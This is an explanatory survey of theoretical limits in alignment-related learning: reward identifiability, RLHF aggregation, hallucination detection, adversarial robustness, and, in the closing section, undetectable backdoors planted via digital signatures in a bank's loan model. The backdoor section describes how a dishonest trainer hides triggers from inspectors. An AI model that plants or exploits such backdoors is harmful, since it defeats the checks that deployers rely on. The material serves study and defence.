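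The usual setting is a Markov decision process. A person moves between states by choosing actions, each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and the reward function assigns a number to each step. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, which is below 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Ordinary planning means finding the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward for a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse problem of inferring the reward function from the policy.

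Many reward functions lead to the same policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell analysed this problem in 2000, in one of the first papers on the subject. For instance, if the reward is the same everywhere, every policy is optimal, so someone with no preferences could behave in any way. They proposed choosing, from the reward functions that fit, the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule is reasonable, but nothing in the data supports it over other rules.

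### Three people who always take the apple

Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn without knowing how rational the person is. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

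Suppose a canteen offers an apple or a slice of cake every day, and somebody always takes the apple. At least three descriptions fit.

| Person | Reward for apple | Reward for cake | Planner | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward | Apple |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward | Cake |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the apple whatever the rewards | Either |

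Watching for longer does not help, because all three take the apple every day. Changing the menu does not separate the rational person from the perverse one either. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner p, written −p, as the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Applying −p to −R therefore gives the same policy as applying p to R, whatever options are available. Asking people what they want also fails, because answering is another action, and the perverse person chooses answers as badly as they choose food.

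In general, for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy, which proves the theorem. Even an observer with perfect knowledge of the policy and unlimited computing power therefore cannot rule out any reward function. This statistical barrier rests on no unproved assumption, and more observations do not remove it.

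If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a helper cannot rule out any reward function, bringing the wrong item can lower the reward by as much as 2. Tossing a coin limits the worst expected loss to 1, and no other strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that extends this result to any environment. It shows that whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

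### Does the simplest explanation win?

The perverse eater sounds far-fetched, and when several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of the planner and the reward function. The matching prior halves a description's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

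This does little to separate R from −R, because adding two minus signs to a program for one pair gives a program for the reversed pair. It also does little to rule out the explanation that someone acts purely from habit. If she has made a thousand different food choices, "she wants less sugar" is much shorter than a list of a thousand habits, but a program can use the same sugar rule to work out each choice, call the result a habit, and set the reward to zero. In general, a short explanation of someone's behaviour also provides a short description of it, and the habit explanation needs hardly anything more than that description. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such degenerate pairs are always within a fixed number of bits of the shortest pair that fits, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly.

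A fixed number of bits can still matter. With 10 bits, the prior can favour one pair over another by about 1,000 to 1, so for a simple and fairly rational person the simplest pair might well be the right one. The sugar example shows why this is unreliable. The sensible description has a reward of minus the sugar content and a planner that maximises it. The perverse description saves a minus sign by using the sugar content as the reward and a planner that minimises it. Which description is shorter depends on the programming language, and further observation will never correct the choice, because both predict every observation equally well.

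Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that for real people the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, in which case preferring simpler pairs would lead to the wrong answer. Their argument is informal. Separating biases from wishes requires a lot of detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what somebody will pay for wine compared with chocolate. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time, so behaviour alone cannot determine them. The conjecture is plausible but unproved, and the ambiguity between R and −R does not depend on it.

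People can judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation. One such assumption might be that people usually take the option they prefer when the choice is easy. That would settle the apple example, but a developer has to add the assumption by hand, and any guarantee then depends on whether it is true.

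### What the data reveal about a known planner

Most methods of reward learning assume a planner. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what would remain unknown about a reward function even with unlimited data of various kinds. They treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into data, and the developer's purpose, such as finding the best policy, as another function g. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The data are still good enough for the purpose if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), so a reward function can be usable even when it is only partially identifiable.

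One common ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, entering the kitchen adds 9 to the reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 10, which discounts to 9 at the time of entry. The two cancel, so no plan becomes more attractive than before. Another ambiguity, redistribution, arises when actions have uncertain outcomes. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 0 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 100 and −100, and the person's actions reveal only the average.

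| Data, in unlimited supply | Assumed planner | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Always takes a best action | Every change that leaves the best actions the same |
| Actions | Errs, but less often when errors cost more | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Comparisons of short or long stretches of behaviour | Errs, but less often when errors cost more | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
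| Comparisons of short or long stretches of behaviour | Never errs | The scale of the rewards, and in some environments much more |

It may be surprising that errors are useful. In the standard model of noisy choice, somebody prefers option a to option b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u is the total reward of an option. If people choose a 73% of the time, its reward is about 1 higher than b's, and if they choose it 88% of the time, about 2 higher. People who never erred would choose a every time in both cases, and the observer would learn only the order. But this works only if people err in exactly the way the formula describes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people seldom fit such models perfectly.

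If the developer only wants the best policy for the environment in which people supplied the data, most of these ambiguities are harmless. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain, because they show only the order of someone's preferences. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to cake might or might not prefer a pear to a coin toss between an apple and cake.

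The ambiguity can be serious in a different environment. Suppose an action with two equally likely outcomes is really worth nothing, but the learner has assigned the outcomes rewards of 5L and −5L, which also average zero. If the odds in the new environment are 60 to 40, the learner values the action at 3L − 2L = L, and L could be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's outcome probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give the action any value. The result depends on letting rewards vary with an action's outcome as well as with the action.

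Data from a second environment can also resolve ambiguity about what people want. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied people who choose actions at random, with better actions made more likely by a known formula. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, supplies only n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The n missing numbers correspond to the long-term value of being in each state, and Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of these values fits the policy. For example, somebody who takes a dull job may enjoy the work or may be counting on a promotion, and we cannot tell which from one set of actions.

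Watching the same person in a firm that never promotes anyone would help identify their reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies determine the reward function up to an added constant if they come from sufficiently different environments, or from two people with the same reward function and sufficiently different discount factors. With 10 states and 4 actions, one policy leaves 10 numbers undetermined, while two policies give 40 equations in 20 unknowns.

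Having more equations than unknowns also makes it possible to test the assumed planner. If no reward function fits both policies, the assumption was wrong. But a person whose errors follow the same formula, and who pursues the exact opposite of their reward, would pass this test in every environment. Cao and colleagues therefore remove the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described, but not the one that Armstrong and Mindermann added.

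### Pooling the answers of many people

Chatbot developers rely heavily on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Many people supply the comparisons, and the reward model usually has no record of who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for any unrecorded influence on people's choices, such as who made the comparison.

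Their example is a chatbot that advises school students about college and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users are well off and would rather read about something else. If mentioning the grant is worth 10 to each poorer student and −1 to each richer one, its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. If it is worth only 1 to each poorer student, the average is −0.6. In both cases 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grant out, so even unlimited comparisons cannot show whether mentioning it does more good than harm. This is a two-world argument, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such data.

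They also prove that standard training instead ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The count gives little weight to how strongly people feel, and raters can gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters sometimes can in elections. Standard training does recover the right order if the hidden influences act like random noise with the same distribution for every option, but a student's income does not act that way.

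Recording each student's income would show who wants to read about the grant, but not how strongly. Numerical ratings would show both. Their average converges on the average utility if people use the scale in the same way, but that is also a normative assumption.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use only comparisons but have the reward model output a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on a dataset in which half of the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness, without labels showing which were which. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round a chatbot's safety training.

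| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, ranked by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking answers by the low end of the range roughly halves the failures with little loss of helpfulness, because it is cautious where people seem to disagree. It does not recover the average utility, which the theorem shows cannot be done.

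Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse values closely, withstand attacks and changes in its inputs, and need only polynomial amounts of data and computing. Großmann points out that people's preferences may also shift, because widespread use of AI can gradually change what they find acceptable. More data of the same kind would then only improve the estimate of their earlier preferences.

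### Correct examples and labelled errors

The kind of data is also decisive in the simpler problem of finding out whether a language model ever states a falsehood. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, model this problem as a game. The true statements form a set K, and the detector starts with only an infinite list of candidates for K. It then receives the members of K one at a time, in any order and with repeats, and can check whether the model can produce any given statement. The detector has unlimited computing power, and it succeeds if its verdict is always correct from some point on.

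Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector given only true statements can succeed exactly when a learner could eventually identify K from the same examples. E. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 had shown that few lists of candidates for K make such identification possible.

Detection fails in a small example where the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The model can produce every statement. An adversary shows the detector statement 1 again and again. If only that statement is true, the model does produce falsehoods, so a successful detector must eventually raise an alarm. When it does, the adversary switches to statement 2 until the next alarm, then to statement 3, and so on forever. The adversary eventually shows every statement, so all of them are true and the model produces no falsehoods, yet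 the detector never stops raising alarms.

Whether a detector exists depends on the list of candidates. A detector does exist for the list containing the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, though Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly use this list as an example where none exists. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far settles on the right answer as soon as the smallest member of K appears, so a learner can identify K and a detector can succeed.

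If the detector is also given false statements labelled as false, it can succeed for every list, which is impossible without them. It passes the model until it finds that the model can produce one of these statements, then raises an alarm. Any falsehood that the model can produce eventually appears among the labelled examples. But as in testing for rare failures, the detector can never rule out that one is still to come. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors it needs.

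Learning values from examples poses a similar problem. Examples of acceptable actions are consistent with the theory that every action is acceptable, so someone must also supply examples of unacceptable actions to refute it.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Even the right kind of data has to come from people, and *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much they must provide. Its model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible situations. The agents differ in their beliefs and in their partial information about the situation. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every objective, the expected values of any two agents differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

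Nayebi's main lower bound is that in the worst case any method of communication needs at least of the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. Computing power does not help, because no calculation can produce information that only another agent has. Suppose two agents each hold a private number between 0 and 1 and the objective is the average of the two. Each bit that one agent sends can halve the other's uncertainty, so a tolerance of 1% takes about seven bits, however clever the agents are. A hundred unrelated objectives take a hundred times as many. The barrier resembles sample complexity in that more communication does overcome it, at a price.

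The N² factor is less well supported than the M factor. The proof in an earlier version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), gives each agent a private number, requires all the agents to agree on the sum, and counts the bits separately for each pair. If the agents instead sent their numbers to one coordinator, who sent back the total, the cost would grow roughly in proportion to N. In a summary of the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi also plays down the N², remarking that AI systems need to agree with people but not necessarily with one another. That too would make the cost proportional to N.

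With 100 objectives, 1,000 agents and a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives about 660 million bits, ignoring constant factors. If each agent answers a yes-or-no question every ten seconds, this would take each of them about a working year, compared with under two hours if the formula had N in place of N².

Nayebi also proves that agents can always reach agreement after at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. This bound is too large to be practical, since N⁷ is 10²¹ for 1,000 agents. For some natural ways of communicating, the lower bound also grows in proportion to D, the number of possible situations, which is often astronomical. Agents that have limited computing power and learn from samples tend to miss rare situations with high losses, for the same reason that a tester misses rare failures.

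Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of objectives before trying to align a system, and concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety. The post suggests starting with a short list that keeps a system open to correction and shutdown, while proposals such as debate between AI systems aim to learn more from each question put to a person. Aligning a system with a shorter list certainly takes less work. But the main bound rises only in proportion to M, the number of objectives, so it makes "all human values" unattainable only if they amount to an astronomical number of unrelated objectives. Real values overlap, and someone who knows what a friend thinks of one lie can usually guess what the friend would think of another. A language model also learns a great deal about human values from its training text before anyone tries to teach it more.

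A more basic difference from real value learning is that all the model's agents know the objective functions and disagree only about the situation. One could treat people's wishes as part of the situation, but then the agents would have to know how messages relate to wishes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour cannot reveal this. The criterion is also symmetrical, so the agents satisfy it equally well whether the AI system learns what the people think or persuades them of something false.

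## Classifiers that resist small changes to their input

People who see a cat in a photograph still see one if every pixel becomes very slightly lighter or darker, but an image classifier often changes its answer. For most networks, an attacker can find a change too small for people to notice that turns the answer from "cat" to "truck". Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Ordinary training produces this weakness without anyone planting it, and harmful prompts exploit a similar weakness in chatbots.

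The robust error of a classifier f is the probability, for a random input x with correct label y, that

f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in B(x),

where B(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may use. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust error. A single failure anywhere in B(x) counts, so a promise of low robust error combines a PAC guarantee about x with an every-input guarantee about B(x).

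Robustness is usually tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the attacker may change each number by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly but has a robust accuracy (the share classified correctly under attack) of zero.

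Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, set out four possible explanations:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Learning one takes too many examples.
3. A modest number of examples is enough, but no efficient algorithm can find the classifier.
4. An efficient algorithm exists, but nobody has discovered it yet.

The first explanation has some mathematical support. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) recounts theorems showing that if inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or cube, any division of them into a few large classes leaves most inputs close to a boundary. But *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that real image classes are too concentrated for these theorems to apply, although smaller changes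 did fool networks as image resolution rose. People are also a counterexample, since they recognise the altered photographs easily. The serious dispute is about the other three explanations.

### A task that needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued for the second in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their main model, an input consists of d numbers. The average input is a vector θ in one class and −θ in the other, and the entries of θ have a typical size of 1. Each example is its class average plus normally distributed noise in every entry, with a standard deviation σ equal to a small constant times d^(1/4). For large d, the noise in any one entry is therefore usually much larger than the signal.

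One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies each entry of a new input by the matching entry of an example from the first class and adds up the results. If the total is positive, it assigns the input to the first class. The signals all shift the total in the same direction and together contribute about d, while the noise mostly cancels.

An attacker's changes don't cancel. If the attacker may change each entry by ε, every change can push the total in the wrong direction, by ε times the size of the weight on that entry. The weights come from one noisy example, so they are about σ in size, and the attack shifts the total by about εσd. This outweighs the signal once ε exceeds roughly 1/σ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights to σ/√n. The attack then fails if εσ/√n is well below 1, so the learner needs a number of examples of the order of ε²σ², which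 is proportional to

ε²√d.

For d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. Doubling the width and height of the images would double this to about 111. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these figures show how the requirement grows, not actual counts.

Schmidt and colleagues also used a two-world argument to prove that no learner can do much better, however much computing it uses. Suppose θ is random, and the learner's best estimate of it after n examples is z. As far as the learner can tell, the next input is z plus noise if it comes from the first class and −z plus noise if it comes from the second. If every entry of z is smaller than ε in magnitude, the attacker can make the two classes look identical by subtracting z from inputs of the first class and adding it to inputs of the second. Every classifier then has a robust error of at least one half. With few examples the best estimate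 is close to zero, so this attack works until n reaches the order of ε²√d / log d. The same change defeats every classifier, which may help explain why adversarial examples designed for one network often fool another.

The number of extra examples needed depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every entry is +1 or −1, one example is enough for both kinds of accuracy, because rounding each entry to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1. A classifier that only adds up weighted entries cannot round, and it again needs around √d examples.

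Schmidt and colleagues then tested real images using adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging change to each training image and adjusts the network to classify the changed image correctly. On CIFAR-10, the network learned to resist attacks on nearly all its training images, but its robust accuracy on new images was only 47%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of about 87%. On a collection of more than 600,000 house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy. On handwritten digits, which are almost purely black and white, robust accuracy reached about 90%. A built-in rounding step greatly reduced the number of examples needed for the digits but made no difference on CIFAR-10.

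A shortage of data could explain these results, but so could a training method that makes poor use of its data. The lower bound for noisy vectors does not apply to photographs.

### Does robustness always cost extra data?

Learning theorists have asked the same question about the VC dimension, which determines how many examples ordinary PAC learning needs. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that any class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, but only if the learner may be improper, meaning that it can output a classifier from outside the class.

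Their counterexample for proper learners is a class of classifiers with a VC dimension of 1. In a small version, there are 300 images whose correct label is always "yes". Every classifier in the class answers "yes" to all of them, but each has flaws near 100 of them, where it answers "no" to a slightly altered version. No two classifiers share a flaw. Only 200 of the images occur in practice, and one classifier is perfectly robust on these because its flaws all lie near the other 100. A learner that has seen 100 of the images that occur can choose a classifier with no flaws near them, but it cannot tell which of the 200 images it hasn't seen also occur. About half of its classifier's flaws will be near images that do, giving a robust error of around 25%. Learners with more data fail on larger versions of the example.

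A majority vote of any three classifiers solves the problem, because no two share a flaw and so at least two of the three are right about any altered image. But the vote is not in the class, so a proper learner may not output it.

The method of Montasser and colleagues worked for every class, but their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 20, the bound could exceed the ordinary requirement by a factor of about two million. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) removed this exponential factor. Both papers proved that when some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, robust learning takes no more examples than the ordinary PAC bound, up to a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri also extended the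 result to classes with no perfectly robust classifier.

Both methods train classifiers robustly on many random selections of the examples and take a majority vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each selection keeps every example with probability one half. A classifier can fail near a training example only if its selection left that example out. For the vote to fail near many examples, a large share of the selections would have to leave out the same large group, but only one selection in 2^r leaves out any given group of r examples. Therefore, if each example is left out of training in turn, the vote fails near the left-out example in at most 60 times the VC dimension cases. With a VC dimension of 100 and a million examples, the average robust error is at most 0.6%.

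This is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. The PAC bound covers the worst-case distribution, for which learning a weighted sum of 3,072 numbers takes thousands of examples even without an attacker. Their noisy vectors are an unusually easy case, in which ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs a number that grows like √d, still far below the PAC bound.

The 2026 methods assume that the learner can find which classifier in the class makes the fewest robust errors on a given set of examples. Montasser proved that for some classes, any learner relying on such a procedure must run it a number of times exponential in the VC dimension, however many examples it has. For a VC dimension of 20, that is about two million runs. Many natural classes require only a modest number of runs, but even one run may take too much computation.

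### Tasks that need more computing

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn had already argued in 2018 that a shortage of data was probably not the main obstacle. If a list of candidate classifiers includes a robust one, a few examples are enough to reject each bad candidate with high confidence, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list. A list of 2^3072 candidates needs a few thousand examples, up to constant factors. Checking that many candidates is infeasible, so the remaining question is whether there is a faster method.

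They built a task that a large family of algorithms, called statistical-query learners, cannot solve any faster. Such a learner asks for the average of some quantity over the whole distribution, such as the fraction of images that have a dark corner and the label "cat", and receives the answer with a small error. It never sees individual examples. Most standard methods can work this way, including gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, in which each step needs only the average effect of the examples. Estimating an answer to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples.

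In the task, the two classes have almost the same bell-shaped distribution in most directions. They are far apart in a few hidden directions, but even there their means, variances and many similar averages match those of the bell curve. A query therefore gets nearly the same answer wherever the hidden directions lie, unless it probes close to them. Bubeck and colleagues proved that a statistical-query learner needs a number of queries exponential in d to become robust, even if the error in each answer is exponentially small. Learning without robustness is easy, because the inputs also contain a weak signal of the label, which an attacker can erase with a tiny change.

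This lower bound needs no unproved assumption, but it applies only to statistical-query learners. Other algorithms can sometimes learn rules that these learners cannot learn efficiently. One such rule outputs whether the sum of certain input bits is odd or even, and an algorithm can quickly find those bits by solving linear equations. Ruling out every efficient algorithm requires an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains.

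*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which a learner has to tell random strings from the output of a pseudorandom generator with a secret key. The generator's outputs are so sparse that a random string is almost never near one, so a robust classifier exists. About as many examples as the key has bits are enough to determine this classifier. But an efficient learner that did better than chance would refute the standard assumption that it is hard to tell which numbers are squares modulo the product of two large secret primes. Adding a bit that states the label makes ordinary classification trivial, but robust classification stays hard because an attacker can overwrite that bit.

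Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed that even with the key, the only known efficient classifier for this construction has to try every combination of altered bits, which is feasible only if the attacker may alter a small fixed number of them. They fixed this weakness with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the original can be recovered after damage, and they assumed only that one-way functions exist.

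Each example in the task uses an error-correcting code to encode a random string and one further bit. In one class, a secret key and the string determine this bit, and the other class has the opposite bit. Someone with the key can identify the class even after an attacker has altered an eighth of the code, by correcting the errors, recomputing the bit from the string and comparing it with the encoded bit. Without the key, the bit looks random to any efficient learner. A learner with unlimited computing power could find a 256-bit key from about 300 labelled examples, because each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys.

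The three constructions predict different remedies.

| Task | Would unlimited computing help? | Would more examples help? | What other information would help? | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes of noisy vectors | No | Yes | The true class averages | None |
| Classes that differ in hidden directions | Yes | No, for statistical-query learners | The hidden directions | None, but other learners might succeed |
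| Classes that differ by a pseudorandom bit | Yes | No, for efficient learners | The key | One-way functions exist |

### Could photographs hide a cipher?

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. If an efficient robust classifier exists for some task but no efficient algorithm can learn one, then one-way functions exist, and the task can be used to build secret-key encryption. The proof takes examples from the two classes after an attacker has altered them. The robust classifier can distinguish the two resulting distributions, so they are statistically far apart, but no efficient learner can distinguish them. Cryptographers know how to build a one-way function from any such pair.

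They call this a win-win result because we get either a robust classifier or new cryptography. They would find it very surprising if pictures of everyday objects gave rise to encryption, so they optimistically suggest that robust classifiers for natural tasks can be learned efficiently and that researchers haven't found the right algorithm.

This is a reasonable argument against the most extreme kind of hardness, but not against milder kinds. The theorem applies only if one efficient attacker reduces every efficient learner to guessing. A task on which efficient learners could never exceed 75% robust accuracy would be a serious problem for safety, but the theorem would not imply that a cipher could be built from it.

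### What real networks suggest

Real classifiers have improved far beyond guessing, which on CIFAR-10 would give 10%. The figures below come from RobustBench.

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
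| Adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last of these was still top of the leaderboard in April 2026. All the robust accuracies are upper limits, because an image counts as safe when known attacks fail to find a damaging change. The robust accuracy of one lower-ranked entry fell from 18.5% to 7.4% under a stronger attack.

The programs that generated the synthetic images were trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so the images contain no information about cats and trucks that was missing from the original photographs. RobustBench therefore classes networks trained on them as using no extra data, and their gains do not support the second explanation, that robustness needs more data. Much of the improvement since 2018 must have come from extracting more from the same data, with larger networks and far more computing, so the 47% that Schmidt and colleagues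 reported was not a statistical limit.

A shortage of data may still explain part of the remaining gap between robust and ordinary accuracy. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes and a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list is 42.66%, compared with 75.22% on unaltered images. CIFAR-100 is also harder in other ways, so comparing the two datasets doesn't isolate the effect of data.

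Training on more real photographs seems to improve robustness only slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, while a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images resisted attacks better than others trained on much larger collections. The models also differed in design and training method, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide.

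The choice of training method can matter more than either. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) uses 100-dimensional noisy vectors much like those of Schmidt and colleagues. With enough data, adversarially trained models came close to the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve. A model of the same depth with ordinary training stayed far from it despite abundant data. On real photographs, adversarial training substantially improved robust accuracy but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy.

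Adversarial training is only as good as its search for damaging changes, and a good search takes a lot of computing. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a 2026 study of adversarially trained text classifiers, spam filters of every size missed the target of at most 10% successful attacks when trained against a weak attack. Filters trained against a stronger attack reached it, and larger ones needed less computing for defence relative to their original training. This is evidence against the idea that robustness becomes harder to learn as models grow, though the attacks had a fixed budget and the tasks were simple.

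The evidence fits the fourth explanation best, because better algorithms and more computing have repeatedly raised robust accuracy and nothing suggests that photographs contain anything like a cipher. But after more than a decade of work, classifiers are still less robust than human vision. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for this gap. They collected inputs that a network assigns to one class, such as "cat", with at least 90% confidence, and measured in how many independent directions those inputs vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20. The network's "cat" region fills so much of the space that every photograph of a truck lies close to it, and most inputs in the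 region look like random noise to people.

Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust, but even in the most robust network the regions had around 250 dimensions by the same measure. In the few classes with the fewest dimensions, some sampled inputs began to look like horses, dogs and deer. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires shrinking these regions to roughly the size of their human equivalents. The correlation supports this, but does not show whether the remaining obstacle is data, computing or network design.

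## Finding a backdoor in a trained model

Ordinary training leaves adversarial examples that anyone can look for, but a dishonest trainer can also plant a weakness on purpose and keep secret how to use it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on records it kept back. But the firm may have planted a backdoor that lets it turn any application into a trigger, which the model will approve, by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could sell this service to applicants. The bank's accuracy figures would still look normal, because hardly any ordinary application is a trigger.

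The bank wants to check the model for a backdoor on delivery. Whether any efficient inspection can find one depends on what the bank can see and how the firm planted the backdoor.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues call a model clean if it comes from an honest run of an agreed training algorithm. A dishonest trainer runs a different algorithm, which produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can efficiently make a small change to an input that reverses the model's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if the models from the two algorithms are computationally indistinguishable, meaning that no efficient inspector can do noticeably better than guessing whether a model is clean.

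Black-box undetectability requires this for inspectors who can only query the model, while white-box undetectability requires it even for inspectors who have the architecture, all the weights and the training data.

The definition compares everything the two algorithms might produce, so it also limits the dishonest trainer. If honest training nearly always gives an accurate model, dishonest training must do so too, or a simple accuracy test would expose it. The definition also means that inspecting the model gives the buyer almost no evidence about whether the trainer was honest. A bank that put the chance of a dishonest trainer at 1% before a clean inspection should still put it at about 1% afterwards. It needs some other reason to trust the model, such as the firm's record or some control over the training.

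### Easy to check, hard to find

The black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is the minimal assumption of cryptography. Under that assumption, a dishonest trainer can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor with any training procedure.

The proof relies on digital signatures, which software companies attach to their updates. A phone can check a signature with the company's public key, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid one. A program can therefore recognise a valid signature without containing anything that would help someone forge one. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that this difference between checking and forging hides the backdoor. The model can easily check whether an input meets the hidden condition, but a tester without the key cannot feasibly find an input that does.

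If meeting the condition by luck is as unlikely as guessing a 256-bit number, three billion tests would have less than one chance in 10^67 of including a trigger. That many tests, if all passed, would be enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a billion. Choosing the tests carefully would not help, because an efficient way of finding triggers could also forge signatures efficiently.

For the same backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger result that even someone who reads the whole model cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. Seeing other people's triggers also does not help anyone make a new one, which the paper calls non-replicability.

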